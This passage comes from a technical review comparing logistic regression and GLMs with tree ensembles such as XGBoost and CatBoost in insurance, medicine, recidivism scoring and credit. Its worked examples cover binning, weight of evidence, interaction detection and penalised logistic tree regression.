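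Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck (2026), in *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?*, found that a GLM predicted claim counts better than XGBoost. The GLM's deviance was 0.296 against XGBoost's 0.344 on the French data, and 0.551 against 0.583 on the Belgian data. However, they did not tune XGBoost to the data. They used 500 trees with a step size of 0.01, whereas Henckaerts and colleagues needed 1,400 to 2,700 trees at that step size on the Belgian data.

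The French result also seems too poor to reflect what boosting can do. XGBoost's deviance was 16% above the GLM's, while in the table compiled by Padayachy and colleagues, predicting a single rate for everyone gives a deviance less than 6% above the GLM's. XGBoost's training had probably stopped far too early.

The same study tested TabPFN, the pretrained network that did best on credit data. It did worse than the GLM on claim counts in both countries. One likely reason is how the models handle exposure, the part of the year that a policy was in force. A GLM can require expected claims to double when exposure doubles, but TabPFN must learn this relationship from the data. It was competitive on the cost of claims, where there are fewer records. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) similarly concludes that strong results on general benchmarks don't yet establish a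 consistent advantage in insurance pricing.

The size of the accuracy gap depends partly on the amount of data. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, trained GLMs and neural networks on growing samples of one motor portfolio. With about 200,000 records, an ordinary network was slightly worse than the GLM (0.29424 against 0.29343, where lower is better), and the best network was only 0.2% better. With 4 million records, the best network was 1.1% better. The GLM had almost stopped improving after the first million. Richman did not test tree ensembles, so boosting might overtake the GLM at a different sample size.

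### Medicine

The best-known medical comparison is a 2019 review, by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues, of studies that tested machine learning against logistic regression. According to *COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, the two methods' average AUCs were no different in comparisons with a low risk of bias, but machine learning was ahead in those with a high risk. The review could not compare how well the methods' predicted probabilities matched actual rates, because too few studies reported this.

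A comparison is at risk of bias if it favours one model, for example by giving it more variables or by testing the models improperly. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models* treats the gain in studies at risk of bias as a potential advantage of machine learning over analysis led by people. A simpler reading is that unfair comparisons exaggerated the gain. In *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication*, three of the 12 studies had a high risk of bias, and all three had used different variables for the two kinds of model.

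Later reviews have also found little benefit from machine learning. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* cites a review of five-year breast cancer survival prediction that found negligible improvement over regression. The paper itself found that many machine learning studies had too few patients, and suggests that this may hurt machine learning more than regression.

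Logistic regression works better than a tree on a small sample because it uses every record to estimate each weight, while a tree estimates each group's risk from only the records in that group. Suppose a hospital has records of 500 patients, of whom 10% died, and a tree divides them into eight equal groups. Each group has about 62 patients, so the standard error of its death rate is about 3.8 percentage points, and the tree can hardly distinguish a true risk of 14% from one of 10%. With 50,000 patients, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the difference is easy to detect.

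Sample size could therefore plausibly explain much of the missing advantage, but the reviews don't prove it. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models* reports that machine learning has done better in health care studies with large data sets and many parameters. Because those studies had more parameters as well as more patients, sample size may not be the whole reason.

The regressions in these comparisons may also have been weaker than necessary. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a systematic review, criticises how studies handle variables such as age and haemoglobin. If both low and high values of a variable are dangerous, a regression that assumes a straight line will miss the pattern. Machine learning could then predict better without finding any interactions. This makes the lack of an average gain in the fairer studies more striking.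 Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, call for researchers to shift from debating models to improving data.

### Criminal justice

US courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. One of the most widely used tools is COMPAS, a proprietary product of Equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes it as using 137 questions put to defendants, including ones about their friends' drug use and whether a parent ever went to prison. COMPAS converts the answers into scores from 1 to 10.

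In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a linear model with two variables, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS at predicting reoffending. People recruited online, with no expertise, did about as well. Lin and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, largely replicated the result for people. Their participants classified 64% of defendants correctly with immediate feedback and 62% without it. COMPAS classified 65% correctly, and the researchers' own logistic regression 68%.

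These results don't compare a linear model with a tree ensemble, although they are often cited as evidence that complex models add nothing. Equivant keeps the COMPAS formula secret, and it may be fairly simple. The results do show that asking many more questions doesn't necessarily improve predictions. A tree ensemble would also be limited by missing information, because reoffending depends on later events that no questionnaire can capture, and the records show only the offences that the authorities detect.

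### When is the gap large?

The strength of the curved effects and interactions in the data limits how far an ensemble can outperform a linear model. An additive model can represent curved effects but not interactions, so comparing it with the ensemble shows roughly which matters more. In Chevalier and Côté's results, curved effects alone account for nearly all of CatBoost's gain on the swauto data and about three quarters of it on the Belgian data. On freMPL, the additive model beat CatBoost.

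Interactions seem more important in the French liability data. In the figures compiled by Padayachy and colleagues, the additive model closes only 28% of the gap between the GLM and the best network. The network in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025), which combines variables in pairs, closes 85%. On pg15training, CatBoost was also well ahead of the additive model, but XGBoost and LightGBM were not. One variable there has up to 471 categories, so CatBoost's advantage may come partly from how it handles categories.

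Noise and sample size determine how much of this structure an ensemble can learn. The number of claims, deaths or defaults is a better guide than the number of records, because a million policies with few claims contain little information about unusual combinations. This fits the results in lending, where CatBoost's lead almost disappeared with 750 loans and vanished when defaults became very rare. In noisy data, the choice of model can matter even when the gap in deviance is small, since the insurer may still be charging many customers the wrong price.

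The number of variables is a weaker guide to the size of the gap. Nine variables form 36 possible pairs, which an analyst can check individually, but 100 form 4,950. An ensemble should therefore have more interactions to find in wide data, and Henckaerts and colleagues suspected that more variables would have increased boosting's profit. But the five insurance portfolios, with six to 13 variables each, show no clear pattern. The gap also tends to be small where a few variables summarise most of the risk, as current arrears do for borrowers and previous convictions may do for defendants.

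## What does a linear model miss, and how much do binning and hand-made terms recover?

A plain linear model misses curves, thresholds and interactions, which tree ensembles find. Lenders have long dealt with curves and thresholds by binning, which means cutting a variable into ranges and giving each range its own weight. Interactions are harder to add by hand because the analyst must find the right combinations of variables. The benefit of binning varies widely. On one popular data set, it raised the AUC of a logistic regression from 0.69 to 0.83, probably in large part because the raw variables contained extreme values and codes that ruin a linear fit.

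### Curves, thresholds and interactions

A curve is an effect that changes gradually, without the sudden jump of a threshold. An extra 500 euros of monthly income may matter a lot to someone who earns 1,000 and hardly at all to someone who earns 8,000, but a linear model gives both the same credit for it. Curves and thresholds each involve one variable, whereas an interaction involves at least two. Suppose a lender finds these default rates:

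| | No arrears | Arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Low card utilisation | 2% | 6% |
| High card utilisation | 4% | 30% |

In log-odds, the low-risk group is at −3.89. High utilisation alone adds 0.71 and arrears alone add 1.14. If the effects simply added up, borrowers with both would be at −3.89 + 0.71 + 1.14 = −2.04, which is a default rate of 11.5%. The actual rate is 30%. To fix this, the analyst can add a product term, which equals 1 only when both conditions hold:

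$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-3.89+0.71\,h+1.14\,a+1.19\,h\,a$$

Here h is 1 for high utilisation and a is 1 for arrears. The extra 1.19 brings the last group back to 30%.

Regression software chooses the weights that best fit all four groups together, so a model without the product term would not predict 11.5%. If 7,000 borrowers have neither problem, 1,500 have only high utilisation, 1,000 have only arrears and 500 have both, the fitted rates are 1.6%, 5.7%, 8.5% and 25.0%. The model understates the risk of borrowers with both problems and overstates the risk of those with only one by about 40%, so a lender that priced by these estimates would overcharge borrowers with one problem.

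But the order of the four groups hasn't changed, so the AUC is the same with and without the product term. An interaction affects the AUC only if it changes the ranking, which can happen once other variables are in the model. An ensemble can therefore capture a large, real interaction and still have only a small lead in AUC.

### How much of the gap is interaction?

An analyst can estimate how much of the accuracy gap comes from interactions by limiting boosted trees to a single split each. Every tree then uses just one variable, and the trees add up to one step-shaped curve per variable, so the model can represent curves and thresholds but not interactions. Suppose a plain logistic regression has an AUC of 0.74, boosted one-split trees 0.77 and deeper boosted trees 0.78. Curves and thresholds then account for three quarters of the gap and interactions for the rest. The comparison is fair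 only if the analyst tunes the two boosted models separately, since one-split trees usually need more rounds.

Curves and thresholds are harder to tell apart. An analyst can compare the one-split trees with a model that fits smooth curves, but a smooth curve with a steep section looks much like a threshold.

In insurance, Chevalier and Côté's results suggest that the split differs a lot between portfolios, with curves dominating in the Belgian data and interactions in the French. The closest equivalent for credit is a test in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020). It used records of 10,459 applicants for credit lines secured on their homes, published by the credit scoring company FICO. A logistic regression with smooth curves and no interactions predicted best on the test data, ahead of boosted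 trees, random forests and two automated machine learning programs. Modelling interactions therefore gave the trees no overall advantage on the test data, but the test set had only 2,615 people and the differences were small, so the data may still contain some interactions.

Friedman's H-statistic measures the interaction between a particular pair of variables. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built it on partial dependence, which is a model's average prediction after setting a variable to the same value for everybody. If two variables don't interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate ones. The statistic measures how far this fails:

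$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_i\left[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})-F_j(x_{ij})-F_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

F_jk is the joint partial dependence of variables j and k, and F_j and F_k are their separate partial dependences. Each is shifted to average zero, and the sums run over all borrowers i. For the four groups above, with equal numbers in each, H² is 0.07, which means that only 7% of the variation in log-odds comes from the interaction. A low H² does not make an interaction unimportant, since this one raises a default rate from 11.5% to 30%.

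A high value of the statistic also doesn't prove that an interaction matters. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) explains that the statistic is a ratio whose numerator and denominator are both tiny when neither variable has much effect, so it can be large by accident. This happened in a simulation in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018). The statistic missed the one pair the paper identified as truly interacting and gave the highest values to pairs of variables that had no effect on the outcome. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model instead when the aim is to find influential interactions.

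There are also no agreed cut-offs for a strong or weak interaction, and according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) the statistic can even exceed 1. It is slow to calculate, and *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for insurers, warns that calculating it on a subsample to save time makes the result unstable.

More seriously, the H-statistic describes the fitted model, which may differ from how borrowers actually behave. When variables are highly correlated, trees can represent a curve in one of them as an interaction between several. For example, if default risk depends only on income, but in a curved way, a model might fit part of that curve with an interaction between income and house value. The statistic is therefore most useful for shortlisting pairs of variables. The analyst can add each pair's interaction to the linear model and keep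 it only if predictions improve on held-back data.

### Binning and weight of evidence

Binning turns a variable into a flight of steps, so it can follow both curves and thresholds. The analyst could give the regression a separate yes-no feature for each range, but many lenders instead replace each range with a number called its weight of evidence (WoE):

$$\text{WoE}_j=\ln\frac{\text{share of all defaulters who are in range }j}{\text{share of all payers who are in range }j}$$

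Suppose a lender has 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted.

| Utilisation | Defaulters | Payers | Share of defaulters | Share of payers | WoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 120 | 5,880 | 24% | 61.9% | −0.95 |
| 30–70% | 130 | 2,370 | 26% | 24.9% | 0.04 |
| Above 70% | 250 | 1,250 | 50% | 13.2% | 1.34 |

A range's weight of evidence (WoE) is its log-odds of default minus those of the whole population, so a positive value means more risk than average, though some lenders use the opposite sign. A logistic regression on this variable alone would therefore give the WoE a weight of exactly 1. With several variables, the weights are usually below 1, because variables such as utilisation and arrears carry some of the same information.

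Lenders often use the information value to decide which variables to keep. For each range, they multiply the difference between the two shares by the WoE, then add up the results. The total for this table is 0.85. *A Descriptive Study of Variable Discretization and Cost-Sensitive Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Ray and colleagues, 2018) cites a rule of thumb that values below 0.02 are useless and values above 0.3 are strong.

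This screening can discard interactions. Sudjianto and Burakov give an extreme case with two yes-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no, where risk is higher only when the two answers differ. Each variable alone has an information value of zero, so an analyst who followed the rule of thumb would discard both, even though together they predict default.

WoE is especially useful for variables with many categories. *Weight-of-evidence through shrinkage and spline binning for interpretable nonlinear classification* (Raymaekers, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2021) uses a set of 40,000 credit card applications with 289 profession codes. Treating each profession as a separate feature would require 288 weights, while WoE requires only one. But the WoE of a rare profession is unreliable, and it is infinite if nobody in the profession defaulted. To fix this, the researchers pull each category's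 default rate toward the overall rate, more strongly for smaller categories. For example, if two of five people in a profession defaulted and the overall rate is 20%, giving the overall rate a weight of 0.8 produces an estimate of 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%.

Analysts set the ranges using both software and judgement. For their scorecard on the FICO data, Bücker and colleagues had a program repeatedly split each variable in two, as long as each split raised the information value by at least 5%. They then merged by hand ranges that were very small or that broke the required direction of an effect. For example, they joined two of the program's ranges for the time since an applicant's last late payment, because risk did not move steadily in one direction across them all. The finished scorecard used 16 variables, and 20 points doubled the odds of repayment. An applicant using over 59% of their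 revolving credit scored 21 points less than one using under 26%, so their odds of repaying were about half as high.

Even with this careful procedure, applicants with 12 or 13 revolving accounts carrying a balance lost 25 points, while those with 11 lost 7 and those with 14 lost 9. Only about 1% of applicants, fewer than 100 people in the training data, had 12 or 13 such accounts, so the dip could easily be noise. An advantage of the scorecard is that anyone reading it can spot such a dip and remove it.

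Automated binning could make it harder for a lender in the EU to argue that a plain logistic regression isn't AI under the AI Act. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, grades methods by how much of a model's form comes from the data. A regression with a fixed formula gets a low grade and may fall outside the Act, while a decision tree gets a higher grade and probably falls inside. Poretschkin argues that the whole workflow counts, including data preparation and the role of human experts. On that reasoning, a lender whose software finds the cut-offs automatically would have a weaker case than one whose analysts set them.

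WoE can't express an interaction, however well the analyst chooses the ranges. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that 85% utilisation gets the same value in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. In the example with four groups, binning utilisation and arrears more finely would not improve the predictions for borrowers with both problems.

### Splines, ratios, product terms and separate scorecards

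Binning also treats everyone within a range alike, so a borrower at 71% utilisation gets the same points as one at 99%. A spline avoids this by joining short pieces of line or curve at chosen points. The simplest kind adds the feature max(0, u − 0.7), where u is utilisation. This feature is zero up to 70% and then rises, so the slope can change there. The smooth model that did best on the FICO data used curved pieces for 13 variables, with straight lines at both ends of each range, where there are few borrowers.

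Another way to bin a variable is to fit a smooth curve first and then cut it into steps, as Raymaekers and colleagues did for card fraud. A straight line can fail for time of day because midnight is both hour 0 and hour 24, and a line that gives both the same risk has to be flat. The researchers' method split time into six ranges and the amount spent into seven. The stepped version had a slightly higher AUC than the smooth curves, at 0.925 against 0.919, perhaps because steps are less able to follow noise. With only 73 frauds in the data, the difference could also be due to chance.

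A ratio puts an interaction between two variables into one feature. A monthly debt payment of 800 euros is a light burden on an income of 6,000 and a heavy one on 1,500, so debt divided by income can predict better than the two amounts separately. Credit utilisation is also a ratio. Ratios also help trees, because each split uses one variable and a tree needs many splits to approximate a ratio. A fair comparison should therefore give both models the same ratios.

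Product terms work perfectly when both variables are yes-no features, but badly when they are continuous and the real pattern is a threshold. Suppose utilisation is spread evenly between 0% and 100% and the log-odds of default jump by 1 at 90%. The best least-squares approximation using utilisation and its square adds 0.19 at 0% utilisation, 0.46 at 89% and 0.60 at 95%, when the correct values are 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying utilisation by the number of missed payments has the same weakness, because the product rises smoothly from zero and can't stay flat until a borrower crosses a threshold on both variables.

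The analyst can get around this by binning both variables and multiplying the bins, but the number of terms grows quickly. Twenty variables form 190 pairs. With five ranges per variable, each pair needs 16 product terms, or 3,040 in total. Interactions among three variables add 1,140 combinations. Significance tests alone can't reliably identify which pairs to keep, because even if none of the 190 had a real interaction, testing each at the 5% level would still select nine or ten on average.

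Many lenders instead build separate scorecards for different segments, for example one for people with arrears and one for everyone else. This lets the variable that defines the segments interact with every other variable. In the four groups above, high utilisation would double the odds of default in the scorecard for people without arrears and multiply them by 6.7 in the scorecard for people with arrears.

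Splitting a ten-variable scorecard into two segments raises the number of weights from 11 to 22, including intercepts, and each is estimated from fewer defaults. If only 60 people with arrears defaulted, a separate scorecard for them may be less accurate than a shared one, even if the interaction is real. The lender must also pick the right variable to split on, and a second split soon leaves segments too small to use.

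### The baseline problem

A logistic regression on raw variables is a weak baseline, and preparing the data properly can remove much of an ensemble's apparent lead. The clearest case is Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers from a 2011 contest on the data science site Kaggle. About 6.7% of them fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to all ten raw variables and got an AUC of 0.69. Using only the five most informative variables gave 0.68, and binning those five raised it to 0.83.

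The linear model's first problem is utilisation, the most informative variable. Nearly everyone has a value between 0 and about 1.1, but the top 1% of borrowers have values up to 50,708, which would mean using more than 50,000 times their credit limit. Within the normal range, risk rises from 3% among those who use almost none of their credit to 37% among those slightly over their limit. To capture this rise, the regression would need a weight of about 3 on utilisation.

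But the top 1% have an average utilisation of 574, and a weight of 3 would add more than 1,700 to their log-odds, so the model would predict default with certainty. Yet 911 of those 1,500 borrowers did not fall seriously behind. The fitting procedure heavily penalises predictions that are certain but wrong, so the fitted weight was −0.00005, which has the wrong sign and is so close to zero that the regression in effect lost its best variable.

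Special codes cause a subtler problem. Three of the variables count how often a borrower was 30–59, 60–89 and 90 or more days late. A few hundred borrowers have 96 or 98 in all three, which can't be real counts for a two-year period and must be codes. These large values make the three variables look almost identical.

The regression on the five raw variables gave the three counts weights of 0.50, −0.92 and 0.46. These nearly cancel out, so a borrower with 98 in all three has a plausible 3.6 added to the log-odds of default. But the weights are absurd for an ordinary applicant, whose predicted odds of default would fall by 60% after a single payment 60–89 days late. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wrong sign to the overlap between the three variables, and the codes are probably the main reason it is so large.

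These problems barely affect trees. A split at 90% utilisation only separates borrowers above that level from those below it, so a value of 50,708 has no more influence than 0.95. Part of an ensemble's lead over a raw regression on such data therefore comes from tolerating bad data, not from finding subtle patterns among borrowers.

Binning gives a scorecard the same tolerance. In Poretschkin's scorecard, built from the same data, everyone with two or more payments 30–59 days late loses 29 points, so a code of 98 is scored the same as a 2. People with no recorded income get 2 points, between the scores for middle and fairly high incomes. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) uses a similar set-up, with at most five ranges per variable, special values kept separate, and a rule that risk can't fall as utilisation or late payments rise.

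Zhang and colleagues dropped the 20% of borrowers with missing values from the raw model but kept them in the binned one, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. They also didn't test a regression with simple repairs, such as capping utilisation, so we can't tell how much of the gain of 0.14 came from cleaning the data and how much from fitting curves. Much of it probably came from cleaning, because they found that the log-odds rise almost in a straight line with a borrower's percentile rank on utilisation. Capping is also easy, and Friedman and Popescu routinely cap extreme values before using a variable in a linear term, typically at the top and bottom 2.5%.

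On these data, the share of the gap closed therefore depends heavily on the baseline. For example, if the ensemble had an AUC of 0.86, binning alone would close 82% of the gap between it and the raw regression. Dumitrescu and colleagues also start from a raw regression, with an AUC of 0.698.

### Raw, binned and boosted models on the same data

Few studies test all three kinds of model on the same people. *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Biecek, Chlebus and colleagues, 2021) does, using over five million records from Polish online lenders. The table gives its results, converted from the Gini index to AUC, next to those from Zhang and colleagues and from Raymaekers and colleagues.

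| Data | Test | Raw logistic | Binned logistic | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.69 | 0.83 | Not tested |
| Polish lenders | Same period | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.84 |
| Polish lenders | Following three months | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.835 |
| Card fraud, continuous variables only | Held-back half | 0.896 | 0.925 | 0.891 |
| Credit card applications | Ten-fold cross-validation | Not tested | 0.675 | 0.655 |

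In the Polish data, binning made no difference on borrowers from the same period, but it closed more than half of the AUC gap with boosting on later ones. The raw model's AUC fell from 0.825 to 0.80, while the binned model's fell by only 0.005. This suggests that binning helped mainly by making the model more stable, perhaps because it limits the effect of extreme values on the score. On later borrowers, however, the raw and binned models had the same Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, 0.49, compared with 0.52 for boosting.

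The size of the gap also depended on the ensemble. XGBoost's AUC on the later borrowers was 0.805, lower than the binned regression's. The random forest scored far higher than every other model in the original period, at 0.88, but on the later borrowers it only matched the boosted trees in the table.

The binned regression beat XGBoost on both data sets that Raymaekers and colleagues used. The fraud result is weak evidence because the test half contained so few frauds. The result for credit card applications is based on far more cases, with about 8,000 bad applications. Most of the informative variables there were either yes-no features or had straight-line effects, which left little for trees to add. A better-tuned ensemble might have done better than 0.655.

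Most of the more complex models were only slightly better than the scorecard that Bücker and colleagues built on the FICO data. They attribute the small gap to the data's simple structure and their own thorough preparation, and they expect manual preparation to become too costly as lenders use more variables. Their explanation fits LightGBM's small lead over the Norwegian bank's carefully prepared regression.

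In the Polish data, boosting was still 0.015 ahead of the binned regression on later borrowers. Biecek and colleagues plotted the average effect of one of the most important variables in each model, and the curves for boosting and the binned regression were very similar. So boosting's remaining lead may come largely from interactions. An analyst looking for these by hand would have to check 1,953 pairs among the study's 63 variables.

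## Can rules taken from small decision trees close the gap?

Adding rules from trees with one or two splits can make a logistic regression nearly as accurate as a random forest on public credit data, and sometimes equally accurate. The best-known method of this kind, penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR), closed between 74% and 104% of the gap in AUC on four data sets. These figures overstate its value to a lender, because the plain regressions were weak and the comparison left out boosted trees. In four later tests against XGBoost, PLTR matched it once, on a small data set, and did worse three times.

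### How PLTR turns trees into features

Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022) designed PLTR to find thresholds and interactions without a manual search. PLTR first grows many tiny trees and turns their branches into yes-no features. It then fits a logistic regression to these features and the raw variables, with a penalty that removes any that contribute little.

For each variable, the software grows a tree with a single split, at the cut-off that best separates defaulters from payers. If the cut-off for annual income is 30,000 euros, a single yes-no feature for whether income is below that amount describes both groups.

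For each pair of variables, the software grows a tree with two splits. It splits first on the more informative variable, say income at 30,000 again, and then splits one of the resulting groups on the other variable. If it splits the low earners at age 25, the tree has three groups: people who earn more than 30,000, low earners aged 25 or under, and older low earners. The regression already has a feature for low income, so it needs only one more, such as "income up to 30,000 and age up to 25". The older low earners are those who have the first feature but not the second. The age cut-off may differ from the one in the single-split age tree, because the software chose it using only low earners.

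With p variables, this gives up to p threshold features and p(p − 1)/2 pair features. For 20 variables, that is up to 20 threshold features and 190 pair features, far fewer than the 3,040 product terms an analyst would need after cutting each variable into five ranges. PLTR has fewer features because it allows only one rule per pair, so it can miss part of a more complicated interaction.

The log-odds of default, η, are then a weighted sum of the raw variables x, the threshold features V with one index, and the pair features V with two:

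$$\eta=\beta_0+\sum_{j}\alpha_jx_j+\sum_{j}\beta_jV_j+\sum_{j<k}\gamma_{jk}V_{jk}$$

With 20 variables, the sum has up to 230 weights besides the constant, and ordinary fitting would give many useless features a weight by chance. PLTR therefore uses the adaptive lasso, a method that the statistician Hui Zou published in 2006. If θ stands for all the weights together, the software solves

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\left\{-L(\theta)+\lambda\sum_k\frac{|\theta_k|}{|\hat\theta_k^{(0)}|}\right\}$$

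L is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns higher probability to the actual defaults and repayments. The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a feature improves the fit by less than the penalty it adds, its weight becomes exactly zero and the feature drops out of the model.

The denominator is a first estimate of each weight, for example from a regression with a ridge penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them. Suppose the first estimate is 0.8 for the income-and-age rule and 0.05 for a rule about age alone. The penalty per unit of weight is then 1.25λ for the first rule and 20λ for the second, so the second is much more likely to be removed. The ordinary lasso applies the same penalty per unit of weight to every feature, and a penalty high enough to remove the weak features also shrinks the strong ones.

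### One applicant

Suppose that after this selection the model uses only income and age, with income measured in thousands of euros:

$$\eta=-2.2-0.02\,\text{income}+0.3\,\mathbb{1}(\text{income}\le30)+0.7\,\mathbb{1}(\text{income}\le30,\ \text{age}\le25)$$

A 24-year-old who earns 26,000 meets both conditions. The log-odds are −2.2 − 0.52 + 0.3 + 0.7 = −1.72, which is a 15% chance of default. A 40-year-old with the same income doesn't get the last 0.7 and has an 8% chance. For a 24-year-old who earns 36,000, neither rule applies, and the chance is 5%.

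Being young therefore counts against only low earners. A plain logistic regression would have to apply the same age weight to everyone. The rule could also be lawful in the US, where Regulation B's limit on using age in a sound scoring system protects applicants aged 62 and over.

### Results in the original study

Dumitrescu and colleagues first tested PLTR on simulated borrowers whose risk depended on thresholds in single variables and in pairs of variables. With four variables, the random forest classified 99.18% of borrowers correctly and PLTR 94.81%. With 20 variables, PLTR was more accurate, at 83.65% compared with 81.20% for the random forest.

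The reversal makes sense because four variables form only six pairs, and a forest with enough data can map all the combinations closely, while PLTR is limited to one cut-off per variable and one rule per pair. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, each with a small effect. A deep tree can use only a few of them before its groups become too small, but a regression can add up as many as necessary. The simulation also suited PLTR, because the researchers built the data from the kinds of effect that PLTR is designed to detect. A model can classify 99% of borrowers correctly only if default involves almost no luck, which isn't true of real loans.

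The real data were four widely used datasets. "Kaggle" is Give Me Some Credit, and "Housing" contains home loans. The comparison included plain logistic regression and a penalised logistic regression with squares and products of the raw variables, the terms an analyst might add by default.

| Data | Plain logistic | With squares and products | PLTR | Random forest | Share closed by squares and products | Share closed by PLTR |
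|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 70% | 103% |
| Taiwan | 0.631 | 0.760 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 91% | 104% |
| Australian | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.930 | 0.934 | −38% | 88% |
| Housing | 0.790 | 0.811 | 0.901 | 0.939 | 14% | 74% |

The tree rules mattered most on Housing, where PLTR closed about three quarters of the gap while squares and products barely helped. On the Taiwanese data, squares and products produced nearly all of the improvement, and PLTR's rules added only 0.018.

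Dumitrescu and colleagues also compared the models by what their mistakes would cost a lender, and PLTR again did better than plain logistic regression.

### How much of the gain comes from the baseline?

The plain regressions used raw variables, and on the Kaggle data, extreme values and codes ruined their fit. Zhang and colleagues reached 0.83 on the same data by binning just five variables. Compared with that result, PLTR's gain is 0.027 instead of 0.159.

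The difference is also large in money. In this example, a lender approves 80% of its 10,000 applicants. Scores are assumed to be bell-shaped, as in the earlier lending example, but with the Kaggle default rate of 6.7%. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid costs 1, and approving one who defaults costs 10.

| Model | AUC | Defaulters approved | Payers refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
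| Logistic, raw variables | 0.698 | 380 | 1,710 | 5,510 |
| Logistic, five binned variables | 0.83 | 234 | 1,564 | 3,904 |
| PLTR | 0.857 | 200 | 1,530 | 3,530 |

PLTR costs 36% less than the raw regression but only 10% less than the binned one. A lender with a decent scorecard should expect a saving closer to 10%, which may still be well worth having.

The Taiwanese data support the same conclusion. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.719 for a binned logistic regression on the same customers, compared with the baseline of 0.631 that PLTR improved on. If the two figures are comparable, ordinary binning would account for about 60% of PLTR's gain. This is a rough estimate because the two studies divided the data differently.

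One weakness of the original study worked against PLTR. The researchers replaced missing values with the variable's average. About a fifth of the Kaggle borrowers have a missing value, mostly for income, so those with no recorded income were treated as average earners. A scorecard would put them in a separate group. A deep tree can partly separate them by splitting income twice, just below the average and just above it. PLTR can't do this because it splits each variable only once per tree.

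### Missing rivals and small data

The strongest model the study compared with PLTR was a random forest, although lenders who want accuracy usually use gradient boosting. This probably made little difference on the Taiwanese data, where Kanziga and colleagues got 0.775 from XGBoost, about the same as PLTR's 0.778. It could matter more on other data, since CatBoost was 0.011 ahead of the random forest on average in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, and XGBoost was 0.04 ahead on the loans in *TabReD*. A method that closes 100% of the gap to a random forest can therefore close much less of the gap to the best ensemble.

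The Kaggle data set has 150,000 borrowers and the Taiwan one has 30,000, but the Australian one has only 690 applicants. At that size, the standard error of an AUC near 0.93 is about 0.01 by the usual approximation, so the table can't show whether PLTR or the forest is better on the Australian data. None of the four data sets resembles a bank's own loan book, which has hundreds of variables and changes over time.

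On the Housing loans, Dumitrescu and colleagues found that PLTR needed rules with three or four variables to get closer to the forest's performance. The software can grow trees that produce these rules, but 20 variables form 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four, and the longer rules are harder to explain to an applicant. A lender whose data contain many interactions among three or four variables has to give up either some accuracy or the short rules that make PLTR attractive.

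### Later tests against XGBoost

Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2020) made the data and code for *Machine Learning or Econometrics for Credit Scoring* public, so other researchers can check the original results. Tests on new data and against stronger competing models provide more informative evidence.

| Test | Measure | Plain linear model | PLTR | XGBoost | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
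| 1,319 card applications | AUC | 0.924 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 100% |
| Boston house prices | Squared error (lower is better) | 23.9 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 72% |
| Lending Club, samples of 5,000 | AUC | 0.757 | 0.813 | 0.879 | 46% |
| Lending Club, later loans | AUC | 0.6653 | Below XGBoost | 0.6687 | Not reported |

The first two tests are from *GAM(L)A* (Flachaire, Hacheme and colleagues, 2022), which Sullivan Hué, one of PLTR's inventors, co-wrote. The perfect result on card applications is weak evidence about lending, because the models predicted whether the card company had accepted an application rather than whether the customer defaulted. One of the variables is the ratio of card spending to income. People who were refused a card have no spending on it, so a single threshold on that ratio nearly separates accepted from refused applicants.

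House prices are a useful test of the method outside credit because interactions matter there. PLTR's error was much lower than that of a linear model with squares and cubes (16.0) but slightly higher than that of an additive model without interactions (13.2). Flachaire and colleagues suggest that rules with three or four variables could improve PLTR.

#### Small samples of Lending Club loans

In a master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, Suleri (2023) compared PLTR with several related methods on five samples of 5,000 loans. To keep the comparison fair, Suleri counted every rule condition and every raw variable, and allowed each rule-based model the same total as the logistic regression. Under this limit, PLTR closed 46% of the gap to XGBoost.

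Suleri also improved PLTR, which normally uses the same borrowers to choose the cut-offs and to estimate the weights. A cut-off chosen to fit one sample looks better on that sample than on new borrowers, so the regression gives it too much weight. Suleri split the training data in half, took the rules from one half and the weights from the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. This raised the AUC from 0.813 to 0.832 and the share of the gap closed to 61%. The correction would probably matter less with a million loans than it did with 3,000 in each training set, because chance affects the cut-offs less in a larger sample.

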